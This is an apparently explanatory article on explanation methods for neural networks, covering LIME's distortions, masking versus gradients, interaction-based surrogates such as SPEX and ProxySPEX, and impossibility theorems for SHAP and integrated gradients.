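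A variable that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, as it should. But the multiplier of aⱼ varies between variables. For the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose variables have equally large effects, Garreau and von Luxburg obtained coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 with a bandwidth of 1. The bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. When they reduced it to 0.53, the second coefficient became zero. This happens when the weighted copies are centred on the middle of the bin, because the averages inside and outside the bin are then equal.

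The multiplier can also be negative. For data with mean 0 and variance 1, and a bandwidth of 1, it is about 1.14 if xⱼ = 1 and −1.14 if xⱼ = −1. The negative sign is correct for the comparison LIME makes, because being in the lowest quarter does reduce the output of a rising function, but a reader who mistakes LIME's coefficient for a slope will get the direction wrong.

Shrinking the neighbourhood does not fix this distortion, because when nearly all the weight falls on copies in the original bins, the ones and zeros hardly vary and the fitted function becomes a constant. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without bins recovers a linear model's weights given enough copies, so the binning causes the distortion.

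A linear model should be the easiest case, so these results mean that standard LIME's coefficients can't be read as slopes in general. They don't establish how large the errors are for a particular network. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg extended the calculation to nonlinear models and found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into boxes and predict a constant in each, as decision trees do.

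### Masking an input and varying its value

For images and text, LIME makes altered copies of the input by replacing patches of the image with a plain colour or by removing words. It then fits a linear function that predicts the network's output from which parts remain. Each coefficient estimates how much a part's presence contributes to the output, whereas a gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input value.

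The slope and the masking coefficient can be quite different. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the slope is 6, but replacing x with 0 changes the output by 9. Han and colleagues point out that the two can differ even for a linear model, because masking gives the weight multiplied by the input's value. If f(x) = 2x, the slope is always 2, while the masking coefficient is 6 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 0. In an image of a digit on a black background, masking with black therefore gives every background pixel a coefficient of zero, even if painting some of them white would turn a 3 into an 8.

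Masking can miss a strong dependence. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so masking x by changing it from 1 to 0 has no effect on the output, even though the slope at x = 1 is about −3.14.

Masking an image does not give a local slope either. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. It therefore depends on the network's behaviour along the whole path, including at half-faded images that users would not submit.

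Han and colleagues showed that which method looks best can depend on the test. They trained a network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 variables, and used each method to pick the least important variables for 100 predictions. When they set those variables to zero, the masking methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input performed best. When they added noise to those variables instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad performed best.

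Whether to vary a feature slightly or mask it depends on the question and the type of input. A loan applicant who might earn 5% more needs to know the effect of a small change in income, which erasing income from the form would not measure. Words have no obvious small changes, so masking is the natural choice for text.

### Interactions between masked inputs

Masking words turns any network into a function of binary variables. Let zᵢ be 1 if word i is present and −1 if it is masked. The output is exactly a polynomial in the zᵢ, with a constant, a term for each word, a term for each pair, and so on. There are no squared terms because zᵢ² is always 1. A linear surrogate keeps only the single-word terms.

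*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Linear methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, although the praise comes from the two words together.

The difficulty is the number of possible groups. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about eight trillion groups of five. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a tool from digital communication, to choose which words to mask, so that the pattern of changes in the output identifies the important groups. In the main experiments, this took between 16,000 and 43,000 runs of the network for each text.

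The table gives the average R² over random maskings for two tasks. The first task uses film reviews and DistilBERT, a small language model trained to recognise positive and negative reviews. The second uses a Llama model with three billion parameters to answer questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts in several sentences. The HotpotQA surrogates predict how probable the model's original answer remains when sentences are missing. A dash means there were too many terms to fit.

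| Input | Linear | Second order | Third order | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Review, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | 0.93 |
| Review, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 |

For short reviews, pairs of words account for most of what a linear surrogate misses. The question-answering task needs larger groups, and even a third-order surrogate leaves 23% of the variance unexplained for the shortest inputs. A full third-order fit is more faithful than SPEX on inputs of 16 to 31 sentences. On the longest inputs, SPEX still leaves 29% to 37% of the variance unexplained.

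These figures describe heavily masked text, because random masking removes each word with probability one half. Nearly every copy of a 1,000-word review is missing between 450 and 550 words, so an R² over such copies is a poor guide to the effect of deleting one word from the complete review. LIME's weighting is meant to emphasize lightly masked copies, but LIME scored almost the same as the unweighted linear fit at every review length.

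*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matched SPEX with about a tenth as many runs of the network. It uses the fact that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. For the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one member were also among the strongest. The method fits a set of decision trees, which learn this kind of structure well, to randomly masked copies of the input, and then extracts the polynomial's coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough. Across four datasets, it was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse linear surrogate.

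The same approach works on a network's parts. Butler and colleagues used as inputs the 96 attention heads, the parallel units that make up a transformer's attention layers, in three layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They switched off random sets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on history questions, then used the surrogates to choose which heads to keep. The model scored higher on new questions with the heads chosen using ProxySPEX than with those chosen using a linear surrogate, so the interactions helped predict the effect of actually removing heads.

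Both papers acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores. ProxySPEX can also miss an interaction, such as exclusive-or, when smaller groups of its inputs have no effect, because its trees find larger interactions by building on smaller ones.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a stronger negative result for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output over a reference set (the baseline). It is linear if, when the network is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, have both properties.

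When a function has only one input variable, completeness alone determines the score, which is the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the output is 2 at x and rising, but the average is 5 because the function is high elsewhere. The score is then −3. If the function changes only far from x, so that the average falls to −1, the score becomes +3. The score therefore cannot show whether the output rises or falls at x.

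The theorem extends this to many inputs. It assumes that the network could be any member of a class that contains simple piecewise linear functions, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Under these assumptions, no rule based on an input's score can reliably tell one local behaviour from another. If a rule correctly identifies one behaviour with probability p in the worst case, it correctly identifies the other with probability at most 1 − p, which is no better than guessing.

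This result rules out a general guarantee that SHAP and integrated gradients answer questions about local behaviour correctly. They could still work on some networks, because training may produce networks much simpler than the worst case. The result does not apply to the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME without bins, because these methods are not complete.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one input by up to 10% of its range and tested how well each method predicted whether raising or lowering it would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

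The image results are harder to interpret. LIME used only 100 copies to estimate at least 784 coefficients, so its fit was poorly determined. A single pixel also has very little effect on a classifier's output. When Bilodeau and colleagues tried smaller changes, the output sometimes stayed the same within the computer's precision, so rounding may have affected some of the comparisons.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear scores cannot represent even some very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, while scores for whole groups can.

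### Questions about small changes

Local linear explanations are best suited to local questions, such as how a slight change in one input affects the output. The gradient is the right quantity for this, however complicated the network is elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to distinguish an output that responds to a small enough change from one that hardly does.

How small the change must be depends on the network. Their statement uses one size for a whole class of networks, which strictly requires a common limit on how sharply the networks' slopes can change. Otherwise a network could be flat at x₀ and rise steeply an arbitrarily small distance away. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for explanations in general. Without assumptions about the model, users learn nothing new about its behaviour from common local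 explanations, but the explanations become informative if users already know that the model is simple or robust. For example, users can apply the error limit ½Mr² to a prediction made from the gradient at distance r only if they know M.

One can also change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed for a network whose output changes by at most L per unit of input. With n random runs, the probability of detecting whether the output moves by ε when one input changes by up to δ is at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of at least 92%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together, and they estimate about 20,000 runs for ten inputs.

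The gradient takes much less computation, because a single backward pass through an MNIST classifier gives the slopes for all 784 pixels. One can then change the few pixels with the largest slopes by the amount being studied and compare the network's new output with the linear prediction.
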